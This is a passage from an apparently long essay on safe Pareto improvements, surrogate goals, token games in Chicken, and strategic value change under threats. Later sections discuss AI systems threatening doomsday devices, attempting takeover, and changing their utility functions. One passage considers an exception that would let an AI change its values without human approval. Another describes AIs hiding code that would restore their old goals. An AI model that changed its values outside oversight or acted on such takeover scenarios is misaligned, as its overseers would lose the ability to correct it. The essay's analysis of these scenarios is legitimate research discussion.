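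*u*ᵢ(Π(*G*′)) ≥ *u*ᵢ(Π(*G*)) with certainty.

Here *u*ᵢ is what the party itself cares about, even if its representative works for a different reward. A surrogate goal is a special case in which only the target changes what its representative cares about.

### Why the new game should go like the old one

The certainty depends on two assumptions about how the representatives play. First, they never choose a strictly dominated action (one that some other action beats whatever the other side does), and removing such actions does not change how they play. Second, once the dominated actions are removed, they play games with the same structure in the same way.

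Two games have the same structure, or are isomorphic, if relabeling the actions and replacing each payoff *v* with *mv* + *b* turns one into the other. Each player can have a different *m* and *b*, but *m* must be positive. Rescaling payoffs this way never changes which of two gambles a player prefers, much as converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit never changes which of two cities is warmer on average.

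Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the assumptions are consistent by imagining a book with one page for each possible structure. Each page recommends an action for each player. Representatives satisfy both assumptions if they cross out the dominated actions, find the matching page and follow its advice.

Real representatives may have reason to choose a dominated action if they can make further commitments of their own or will meet again. The names of the actions can matter too. A commission might find it easier to demand a desert when no soldiers are involved, even if the penalty is the same. Oesterheld and Conitzer also point out that drivers in a real game of Chicken win admiration for risking their lives, so they might lose that admiration if they coordinated to avoid the risk.

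### A safer game of Chicken

The parties don't always need representatives. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example in which two players each choose whether to dare or swerve. The second player can also concede, which leaves her with nothing and gives the first player 8. She always does better by swerving than by conceding, so by the first assumption she never concedes.

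Before they play, the two players sign a binding agreement. Each will write "dare" or "swerve" on a slip of paper, and they will turn the slips over at the same time. This is a token game, because the words have no effect of their own. The agreement specifies what the players must actually do after each result.

| Slips | Original payoffs | New payoffs | What the players do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "dare" | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Hold a lottery: both dare with probability 5/12, both swerve with probability 7/12 |
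| First "dare", second "swerve" | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Second concedes, first pays her 3 |
| First "swerve", second "dare" | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Second concedes, first pays her 5 |
| Both "swerve" | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Second concedes, first pays her 4 |

Every payoff *v* has become 0.5*v* + 2.5. If both write "dare", each now loses 2 on average instead of 9, because

(5/12)(−9) + (7/12)(3) = −2.

The milder penalty might seem to encourage daring, but it doesn't. Let *q* be the probability that the other player dares. In the original game, daring is better than swerving if

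−9*q* + 5(1 − *q*) > *q* + 3(1 − *q*),

that is, if *q* is below one sixth. In the new game the condition is

−2*q* + 5(1 − *q*) > 3*q* + 4(1 − *q*),

which again holds if *q* is below one sixth. A collision costs less, but swerving also pays more, and the two changes cancel out.

Suppose each player is sure that the other will swerve. Both would reject a coin toss to decide who gets 5 and who gets 1, since it would give each only 3 on average. But both can accept the token game, because a player who expects 5 still gets it if he is right and loses less if he is wrong.

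The agreement can't make collisions any milder than −2. Suppose it leaves the winner's 5 alone and moves every other payoff toward it, so that *v* becomes 5 − *m*(5 − *v*). When one player dares and the other swerves, they get 5 and 5 − 4*m*. Their combined payoff can't exceed the 8 that a concession produces, so *m* must be at least one half. With *m* at one half, a collision is worth −2. Giving the winner more than 5 would use up more of the 8 and make collisions worse.

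### Promises that others can check

The parliaments eliminated the harm of war, whereas the Chicken players still collide five times in twelve when both write "dare". The players need something to lose because they decide for themselves. A commission is wary of competing demands only because its parliament will penalize it. If the parliaments decided for themselves under the new rules, they would know that competing demands were harmless, and both would always demand the desert.

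Each country must therefore be able to verify that the other's commission is really working for the artificial reward. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, think this is probably impossible when the decision-makers themselves have a stake in the outcome, because nobody can look inside their minds. They study promises that others can check afterward by watching what happens. Anyone can see whether the first player paid the second her 3, so a court could enforce the promise, or breaking it could damage his reputation. Cryptography can keep each player from seeing the other's slip too early and prove that the lottery was fair.

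Some agreements of this kind need no payments. In one example, melting ice has opened a sea passage between two countries. If one sends its navy to claim the disputed part and the other only makes an announcement, the first gets 5 and the second gets 0. Taking the whole passage would be worth 8 to one country and −1 to the other. Neither would try this by itself, because the international outrage would lower its payoff by 10. But they can agree that the winner of a token game will get the whole passage with probability two thirds and the loser with probability one third. On average, the winner then gets 5 and the loser gets 2, instead of 5 and 0.

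A simpler promise is to disarm, or give up some of one's options, but it can be hard to know whether this would help. Sauerberg and Oesterheld proved that deciding whether any disarmament would be a safe Pareto improvement is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that works quickly on every large game. Oesterheld and Conitzer had proved the same about finding new instructions for representatives. Token games that allow lotteries are much easier to work with, because a computer can find the best one using linear programming, a standard technique.

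A mediator could use the same reasoning to choose a game for other people. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) describes someone deciding which version of Chicken her friends Alice and Bob will play. If her assumptions about how the games are related can take any form, it is again hard to work out whether one game is safely better than another. With natural assumptions like the two above, she can efficiently find every safe improvement by chaining simple inferences.

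### When no such agreement exists

The Chicken players needed the option to concede, although neither would have used it otherwise. Without that option, their best outcomes would be (5, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 5), and no lottery could improve any of these for one player without hurting the other. An agreement that harms nobody must leave such outcomes unchanged. If *mv* + *b* equals *v* for two different values of *v*, it equals *v* for every value, so the agreement would change nothing. Sauerberg and Oesterheld proved in 2025 that a token game alone cannot improve a two-player game that has two such outcomes. Many disputes have at least two, one for each possible winner.

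Their 2026 paper adds three ways around this. The first is to let the players pay each other, as in the example with the slips. An improvement then exists whenever every outcome the players might reach has a total payoff below the highest in the game. If some outcomes do reach that highest total, an improvement still exists if one player gets the same payoff in all of those outcomes, that payoff is the best or worst the player might get, and the player has some other payoff that could rise.

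For example, suppose nobody can concede, and the first player gets 6 instead of 5 when he dares and the second swerves. Only that outcome gives the highest total, 7. The players can therefore keep his 6 and move his other payoffs a fifth of the way toward it, which raises his payoff from a collision from −9 to −6. They can't change the second player's payoffs.

The second way is to promise to destroy some of one's own wealth. This can help when the players can raise one payoff only by raising the other so much that the game's structure would change, because destroying the excess preserves the structure. But in two-player games where token games alone fail, adding this option never lets both players gain.

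The third way uses a bet with an outsider. In the original Chicken game, without the option to concede, the highest total payoff is 6. Before playing, the players sell the outsider a security and split the price. They agree that both will swerve whatever their slips say, and that they will then pay each other and the security's holder so that each player ends up with what the slips would have given them. If both write "dare", each gets 3 for swerving and pays the holder 12, which leaves each with −9. A buyer who thinks each player will write "dare" one time in six should pay up to 24/36, or two thirds of a unit. Nobody collides, and the players are better off by the price of the security.

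The buyer profits when both players dare, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld have to assume that he can't influence them. They also assume that the players can afford to pay, but if the collision would have killed a driver, no payment he could make would be as bad for him as dying.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 350,000 random two-player games to find out how often improvements exist. Each player had between three and nine options, and every payoff was a random number between 0 and 1.

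| Kind of agreement | Games with a safe Pareto improvement | Average gain in total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| New instructions to representatives | 6.4% | 0.042 |
| One fixed result, however the game would have gone | 7.5% | 0.044 |
| Token game | 9.0% | 0.046 |
| Token game, destroying wealth | 10.6% | 0.049 |
| New instructions, with payments | 12.1% | 0.053 |
| Token game, with payments | 46.3% | 0.151 |

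Payments help token games far more than anything else does. But in 71% of the games where a token game with payments was an improvement, only one of the players could gain. Games with random payoffs are also not much like real confrontations, so the figures are more useful for comparing kinds of agreement than for estimating how often rivals could reach one.

### Would both sides sign?

If Bobbesia gave up its army and Aliceland kept one, Aliceland would get 5, so each parliament's instructions have to depend on the other's. Each parliament might tell the commission to follow the new rules if the other country has issued matching instructions, and otherwise to raise an army and demand the desert. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that the parties can sustain any safe Pareto improvement this way, as long as each would have got at least as much in the original game as it could get against an opponent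 trying to hurt it.

This shows that neither side would gain by backing out of an agreement, but they might still never reach one. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) ask what self-interested players would choose if each had its own, possibly mistaken, beliefs about the other. In their example, two AI assistants are scheduling a meeting between their employers. The first time slot is worth 3 to one employer and 1 to the other, the second is the reverse, and the third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its employer's favorite, there is no meeting and both employers get nothing.

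The assistants could instead run programs that renegotiate. Each program bargains as it otherwise would, but if they fail to agree and both name the same fallback, such as the third slot, the assistants take it. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that players will always be willing to use some program like this if they are certain that others won't punish them for it. The proof also assumes that players who are otherwise indifferent prefer more chances to coordinate.

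The players may want different fallbacks, which would bring back the original dispute in a new form. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this by letting each program offer a set of fallbacks that depends on what the other program offers. Under similar assumptions, each player then gets at least the lowest payoff it has in any efficient outcome, meaning one where neither player can do better without hurting the other. In Chicken without the option to concede, that payoff is 1, which is what a player gets by swerving when the other dares. Each of two stubborn players would therefore do at least as well as if it had given in completely.

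But a fallback like this can encourage stubbornness. If a player could count on getting 1 when both dared, he would get 5 or 1 by daring and only 3 or 1 by swerving, so he would have no reason to swerve. Kovarik's merchant faced a similar temptation when the bandits switched to harmless weapons. A player should therefore offer the fallback only to someone who isn't bargaining harder because of it. The Center on Long-Term Risk says that one of the programs in the paper needs revision because it makes the offer unconditionally.

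What counts as bargaining harder is also unsettled. An agent might demand 60% of a pie whether or not the other side joins the agreement, but it might have demanded only 50% if it had known from the start that the other side wouldn't join. Some researchers think the second comparison matters, but the center says it is less clear exactly why it would. In the proofs, each side can also verify what the other would have done in circumstances that never arose, which is much harder than checking that a payment has arrived.

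### What each side keeps

Neither country has to care less about anything to sign such an agreement. The people of Aliceland can hate war as much as before, since only their commission's reward has changed. The Chicken players also keep their values and change only what they will do after turning over their slips. A Stoic, by contrast, has to stop regarding his daughter's death as an evil, and an AI with Armstrong's floor stops distinguishing terrible outcomes from worse ones.

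The guarantee, however, covers only the parties to the agreement. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe the desert as sparsely populated, but the payoffs don't include effects on the people who live there. Two governments could replace a war with a partition that both prefer but that is disastrous for the inhabitants. An agreement protects outsiders only if they would have suffered more from the conflict, or if one of the parties cares about them.

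The stronger bargainer also keeps its advantage. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two AI systems negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share, while the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation, they could agree that if the talks fail, each will try to take over without using the device. That would be far better for everyone, but the second system still demands 80%. Similarly, a Chicken player known to be reckless still gets 5 each time, although the player who swerves now gets 3 instead of 1.

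The center regards this neutrality as a strength because the two sides don't have to agree on what would be fair, and neither has to give up bargaining power by signing. The stronger side would have a reason to refuse an agreement that took away its advantage. But when a decent society faces a ruthless rival, the rival still extracts as much as before and can spend it as it likes.

Both sides must also be able to make binding promises, and the same ability may let them make binding threats. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that AI systems able to read each other's decision procedures might find aggressive commitments more attractive, because others would believe them. If both sides have already committed to incompatible demands, they may be unable to accept anything milder.

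Developers might sensibly forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. But if a war between AI systems then killed everyone, that rule, too, would prevent the AI from ever adopting a surrogate goal. The center suggests an exception that would let the AI adopt one if it had no way to ask for approval.

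## What a society loses when threats shape its moral reflection

People may want to approve any change to an AI's values partly because they are still working out their own. Two centuries ago much of the world allowed slavery, and people still disagree about how much the suffering of a hen or a fish matters. Moral reflection is how a person or society works out what they would value after more thought, evidence and discussion.

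Suppose a society is in the middle of this process when a rival threatens to torture animals unless the society pays. The society could make the threat pointless by deciding that animals don't matter. This would be a strategic value change, because the society would be responding to what its rival might do rather than to anything it had learned about animals.

### Keeping deliberation apart from competition

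In 2021 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a way for people to keep deliberating while their rivals compete with them. He used "deliberation" to mean thinking, learning, talking and settling disagreements. Competition includes business, politics, advertising and war, and it pushes people toward whatever habits and beliefs help them win. Two rivals could agree to stop competing while they deliberate, but they would have to halt economic growth as well as fighting, since either could give one side an advantage later. Christiano preferred to let competition continue but keep it from affecting what each side concludes.

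If people had AI systems they could trust, they could take as long as they liked to decide what they wanted. Meanwhile, each side's AI would earn money, fight if necessary and keep its people safe. Once the people had decided, they could tell the AI how to use the resources it had gathered. But if the systems that compete best turn out to have goals of their own, those goals will shape the future, whatever people decide.

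Christiano had several doubts about how well this would work. People need to talk to deliberate, but every conversation is also a chance to manipulate someone. Rivals could reflect separately for a time, but they would learn nothing from each other and might come back hostile. They might also want to agree on fair treatment before either knows who will be stronger, but the competition could decide that before they finish talking.

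Christiano also worried that separating deliberation from competition would remove a useful check on bad reasoning. A community whose habits of argument lead it to absurd conclusions normally loses influence to others. If an AI protected that community's share of the world's resources, the community could spend it on projects that nobody really likes. Wei Dai pressed this point, suggesting that good habits of reasoning spread from the European Enlightenment largely because societies that had them conquered others or grew richer. He guessed that bad deliberation would reduce the future's potential value by more than half. Christiano guessed about 20%, and thought competition might prevent perhaps a quarter of that loss. On balance, he still favored the separation.

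Adopting values that resist threats seems to breach the separation Christiano wanted, though this is an inference, since he was not writing about such values. If a society stops caring about animals because its rival could torture them, it has let the rival's power settle a moral question. Delegating the bargaining to an AI would not remove the temptation to change values in this way. The AI would have to act on the society's concern for animals, so the rival could extort it through that same concern.

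Not every influence of this kind would be a breach. Christiano thought careful people should look for choices that would make them lose out to competitors and ask whether they endorse those choices anyway. A society could reconsider its concern for animals because of its exposure to threats, as long as the threats did not also determine its conclusion.

### Corrupting oneself for a good cause

Some philosophers think an agent can have good reason to let strategic considerations change its values. Kavka (1978) argued in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* that it can be morally right for a good person to try to become worse.

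He imagined a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, because its enemy would probably see through a bluff. Retaliating would be wrong because it would kill millions of innocent people, and a rational and good leader who knows this cannot intend to do it. But forming the intention would very likely save the nation without harming anyone. The leader should therefore try to acquire worse values, perhaps through reeducation that makes him care more about revenge than about innocent lives, and he should not reform if he already has such values.

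Kavka knew that this conflicts with the common belief that nobody should deliberately give up their own virtue. He described three people in the leader's position. The first refuses to corrupt himself and lets the disaster happen, and we suspect him of caring too much about his own purity. The second succeeds in corrupting himself, which makes us wonder whether he was ever entirely good. The third sincerely tries but fails because his virtue is too strong, and we may admire him most.

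A footnote describes a case closer to that of the society and its animals. A villain credibly threatens to kill a great many hostages unless a good man corrupts himself. If the man refuses, the hostages die so that he can stay good. A society whose compassion gives its rival a reason to torture animals could likewise argue that keeping its compassion would be self-indulgent.

But Kavka's argument applies only when enormous harm is at stake and the corrupted agent is unlikely to end up doing something terrible. He expected few real cases, since bluffing is usually a promising alternative. The leader in his example also knows that retaliation is wrong when he decides to become someone who would retaliate, whereas a society that is still reflecting does not know what it is giving up.

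David Lewis agreed with Kavka about intending to retaliate but found self-corruption artificial. In *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984), he thought people were more likely to deliberately slack off in improving themselves. A threatened society might do the same. It could stop paying for research into whether fish feel pain and leave its old farming laws alone, without ever declaring that animals don't matter. Later generations would find this hard to correct because there would be no decision for them to overturn.

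In *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, MacIntosh (2013) went further than Kavka and Lewis, who thought that retaliating would still be wrong. He argued that if replacing an aim would advance it, a rational agent replaces it and then acts rationally on the new one. On his view, a leader who wants to minimize harm in the world should come to want to minimize all harm except what she must inflict to carry out a deterrent threat. Gauthier's agents had a reason to back out once their threats had had their effect, because their desires had not changed. MacIntosh's leader has no such reason, because backing out would go against what she now wants.

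This looks like bad faith, because she adopted the new aim only for its effects. MacIntosh replied that the opposing view is contradictory. Suppose people are rationally required always to act so as to reduce harm, and rationally forbidden ever to intend an act that would increase it. If forming such an intention is the only way to reduce harm, they are both required and forbidden to do whatever would bring the intention about. He concluded that people are not rationally required to keep any aim in all circumstances. But Lewis's view avoids the contradiction while giving up less, because it drops the ban on intending wrong acts and can still treat harm as something everyone has reason to prevent.

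MacIntosh also pointed out how people acquire their morals. Small children want food, treats and approval. Their parents reward them for caring about fairness and can usually tell when they are pretending, so children do best by sincerely coming to care about it. Most people would agree that these values are no worse for having begun under pressure. But parents generally want their children to become good, whereas a rival that threatens to torture animals wants money and has no reason to care whether the values it produces in its target are better or worse.

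### When every rival changes its values

A society might change its values once and then keep reflecting much as before. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) considers what could happen to very capable AI systems that repeatedly change their utility functions. Such a system would have reason to make a change if it cared how others treated it, others could at least partly observe its utility function, and it expected the change to serve its existing goals. For example, it might make itself hate giving in to blackmail so that nobody would try to blackmail it.

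The pressure grows with the number of competitors. Miller and colleagues imagine many AI systems that meet in random pairs every day and can cooperate only by showing each other that they value cooperation. The more of its utility function a system devotes to influencing others, the more resources it gains. If systems with slightly fewer resources than their neighbors die, the survivors will have given up almost everything else they cared about.

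One of the three authors gives his students a grimmer version. Lord Voldemort destroys a starving city's remaining food, then offers to free from hunger forever the 70% of people who mutilate themselves the most. Unless the citizens can agree on a limit, nearly everyone either accepts death or mutilates themselves almost to the point of death.

The AI systems could also preserve their goals by agreeing on a limit, if they could detect cheating. Miller and colleagues assume that the systems make no such agreement and that all have the same technology. Even then, they say only that the systems might converge on a single utility function. Aggressive systems do well among passive ones and badly among each other, so a mixture might survive. A system that initially wanted paperclips would also probably have ensured that some small part of it always would. States are under less pressure than these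 systems, because a country slightly poorer than its neighbors usually survives. The model is therefore better evidence of the direction of the pressure than of how far it would push states.

In a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether good values could survive this sort of pressure in the very long run. He was fairly hopeful that participants could stop wasteful races they all want to end, because better technology may make agreements easier. He was more worried that good values might themselves be a handicap.

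It isn't obvious that good values put an agent at a competitive disadvantage. An agent that wants happiness can build the same factories and weapons as one that wants paperclips, and differ only in what it does after winning. Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption is that good agents can always do this, but Carlsmith thinks it may well be false. His main example is a locust-like agent, which wants only to grow and consume as fast as possible. It might burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, and nobody could bargain with it to stop, because it wants to burn things up. Good agents may also lose ground because they refuse to lie, have to protect frail humans, or take time to reflect.

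Being easy to threaten would be another such handicap. A compassionate society can copy its rival's weapons, but it would stop being compassionate if it became as indifferent to tortured animals as its rival is.

Carlsmith concluded that the best futures would probably require substantial restraints on competition, such as a ban on creating locust-like agents. This also frightened him, because the power to enforce such a ban could produce tyranny or stagnation. A commenter on the talk was less worried about competition. He put the chance that defenders will have the advantage in space at about 80%, and so expected unrestrained competition with locusts to reduce the future's value by only about 20%.

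There is also a case that competition produces good values. In a keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop in December 2025, Beren Millidge argued that human values are not arbitrary, because they evolved through the same struggle for scarce resources that produced complex life. This may explain why people love their children and stay loyal to their friends. It is less reassuring about concern for hens, which would help a society's rivals more than the society itself if those rivals could exploit it with little effort.

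### Four costs

A society that gives up a concern to resist threats has no reason to think its new values are correct. As Parfit said of useful beliefs, the benefit of holding them is not evidence that they are true. MacIntosh accepts something similar, because he separates what makes an outcome good from what gives a particular person reason to pursue it. Even if he is right that the society could rationally stop caring about animals, their pain may be as bad as before. The society might also have to avoid thinking further about animals in order to stay indifferent. If a new study of pain in fish could revive the old concern, and the threats with it, people would have a reason not to read it.

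The society would then also stop preventing harms that nobody had threatened. If it no longer minds what its rival does to hens, it has no reason to inspect its own farms. Armstrong's limit has the same fault, but only for outcomes below it.

Like MacIntosh's leader, who made only a narrow exception to her concern about harm, the society could go on caring about all suffering except what someone inflicts to carry out a threat. The farm inspections would continue, but the society would abandon the animals its rival holds. It would also have to recognize threats, and the rival could disguise them, for example by torturing animals for a year without making any demand and then offering to sell them.

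Strategic value change also gives the most ruthless rival the most influence over what a society values. A rival can put pressure only on concerns it is willing to violate, so one that would torture anything can put pressure on every concern its target has. If the society stops caring about hens, the rival can threaten dogs, and then children. Like Berlin's king pulling in his frontiers, the society can keep narrowing what it cares about, but the rival chooses what to threaten next.

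Miller and colleagues show how far this could go even if an agent approves of every step. An AI that wants only paperclips forms an alliance with one that wants only thumbtacks, and each adopts both goals to win the other's trust. They then meet a powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they come to share its values. Agreeing is the better choice by their current values, because the three of them could make so many thumbtacks together that even a universe without paperclips would be worth it. They agree, and the first AI ends up hating paperclips, which were all it originally wanted.

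It could have prevented this by committing, when it made the first change, never to make another that was worse by its original values. Similarly, a society could put some of its concerns beyond revision before bargaining over the rest. But a society that is still reflecting may not know which concerns to protect.

Finally, a credible change is hard to reverse. A rival will doubt that a society has stopped caring about animals if the society could easily start again. Miller and colleagues expect AI systems to suspect one another of hiding a way to switch back, such as a virus that restores the old goals after a set time, and to demand evidence that would be hard to fake. A system that had really changed would also search its own code for such a virus, because switching back would be a disaster by its new values. A society could make its indifference convincing by abolishing its animal welfare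 laws, closing its sanctuaries and raising its children to think nothing of cruelty. After a generation, few people would be left who wanted to undo this. MacIntosh counts the stability of new aims as an advantage, and it does help deterrence, but it is a serious drawback for anyone who might have been wrong to change.

### Weighing the gains against the losses

These costs have to be set against the harm that a strategic value change might prevent. Let *c* be the society's credence that animal suffering is truly bad, meaning the probability it gives to this. If it is bad, let *E* be the harm from executed threats that dropping the concern would avoid, and *U* the unthreatened harm that the society would no longer prevent. Let *R* be the resources it would keep by not paying. Dropping the concern is then worth

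*cE* + *R* − *cU*.

Only the harms are multiplied by *c*, because the money is worth having whether or not animals matter.

Suppose the rival makes five threats a year and demands $3 million each time. Each threat is to cause suffering that, if it is truly bad, would be worth $20 million to prevent. The society pays four times and refuses once, wrongly thinking that the rival is bluffing. It therefore loses $12 million in payments, and one executed threat does $20 million of harm. Meanwhile its own laws prevent another $60 million of cruelty. If it convincingly stopped caring, the threats would end but so would the laws. In millions of dollars a year, the change is worth

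20*c* + 12 − 60*c* = 12 − 40*c*.

The society gains overall if its credence is below 30%. At 20% it gains $4 million a year, and at 50% it loses $8 million.

| Case | Executed harm avoided ($m) | Payments saved ($m) | Unthreatened harm allowed ($m) | Dropping the concern beats carrying on as before if *c* is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 20 | 12 | 60 | Below 30% |
| The rival demands twice as much | 20 | 24 | 60 | Below 60% |
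| The laws prevent little cruelty | 20 | 12 | 10 | Anything up to 100% |
| The laws prevent twice as much cruelty | 20 | 12 | 120 | Below 12% |

Kavka's argument is most persuasive when a society's laws prevent little cruelty. The society's concern about animal suffering then leads its rival to inflict twice as much of it as the laws prevent. Even a society certain that animal suffering is bad would therefore do better, by its present values, to stop caring about it.

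When the laws prevent a great deal of cruelty, the society would do better to keep its concern and refuse every demand than to drop the concern, whatever its credence. This would also save the $12 million. Even if the rival carried out all five threats, the harm would come to $100 million, less than the $120 million of cruelty that the society would allow by ceasing to care. If the refusals persuaded the rival to give up, keeping the concern would be better in the other cases too.

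The table also assumes that the rival believes in the change. If it doesn't, it goes on making threats to a society that no longer sees any reason to pay. All five threats then end in torture, which adds $80 million of harm to the $20 million of before. In the original case, a 20% chance of this is enough to cancel the expected reduction in executed harm:

0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 80 = 0.

Dropping the concern is then worthwhile only if *c* is below 20%. If the rival believes the change is real but starts threatening something else the society values, the society may lose as much to threats as before while also allowing cruelty on its own farms.

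The formula treats *c* as fixed, but moral reflection could change it. Suppose the society has 25% credence that animal suffering is truly bad, so that in the original case dropping the concern gains it $2 million a year on average. If the change is permanent, that comes to $200 million over a century. But suppose ten more years of research would settle the question. The society could keep its concern until then and drop it only if it proved mistaken. It would have a 75% chance of saving $12 million a year for the remaining 90 years, which is worth $810 million on average.

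The society would do slightly better still, at $830 million, if it could stop caring about animals for ten years and then follow the research. But its rival might not believe in a temporary change, and a society that had really stopped caring would have little reason to pay for the research.
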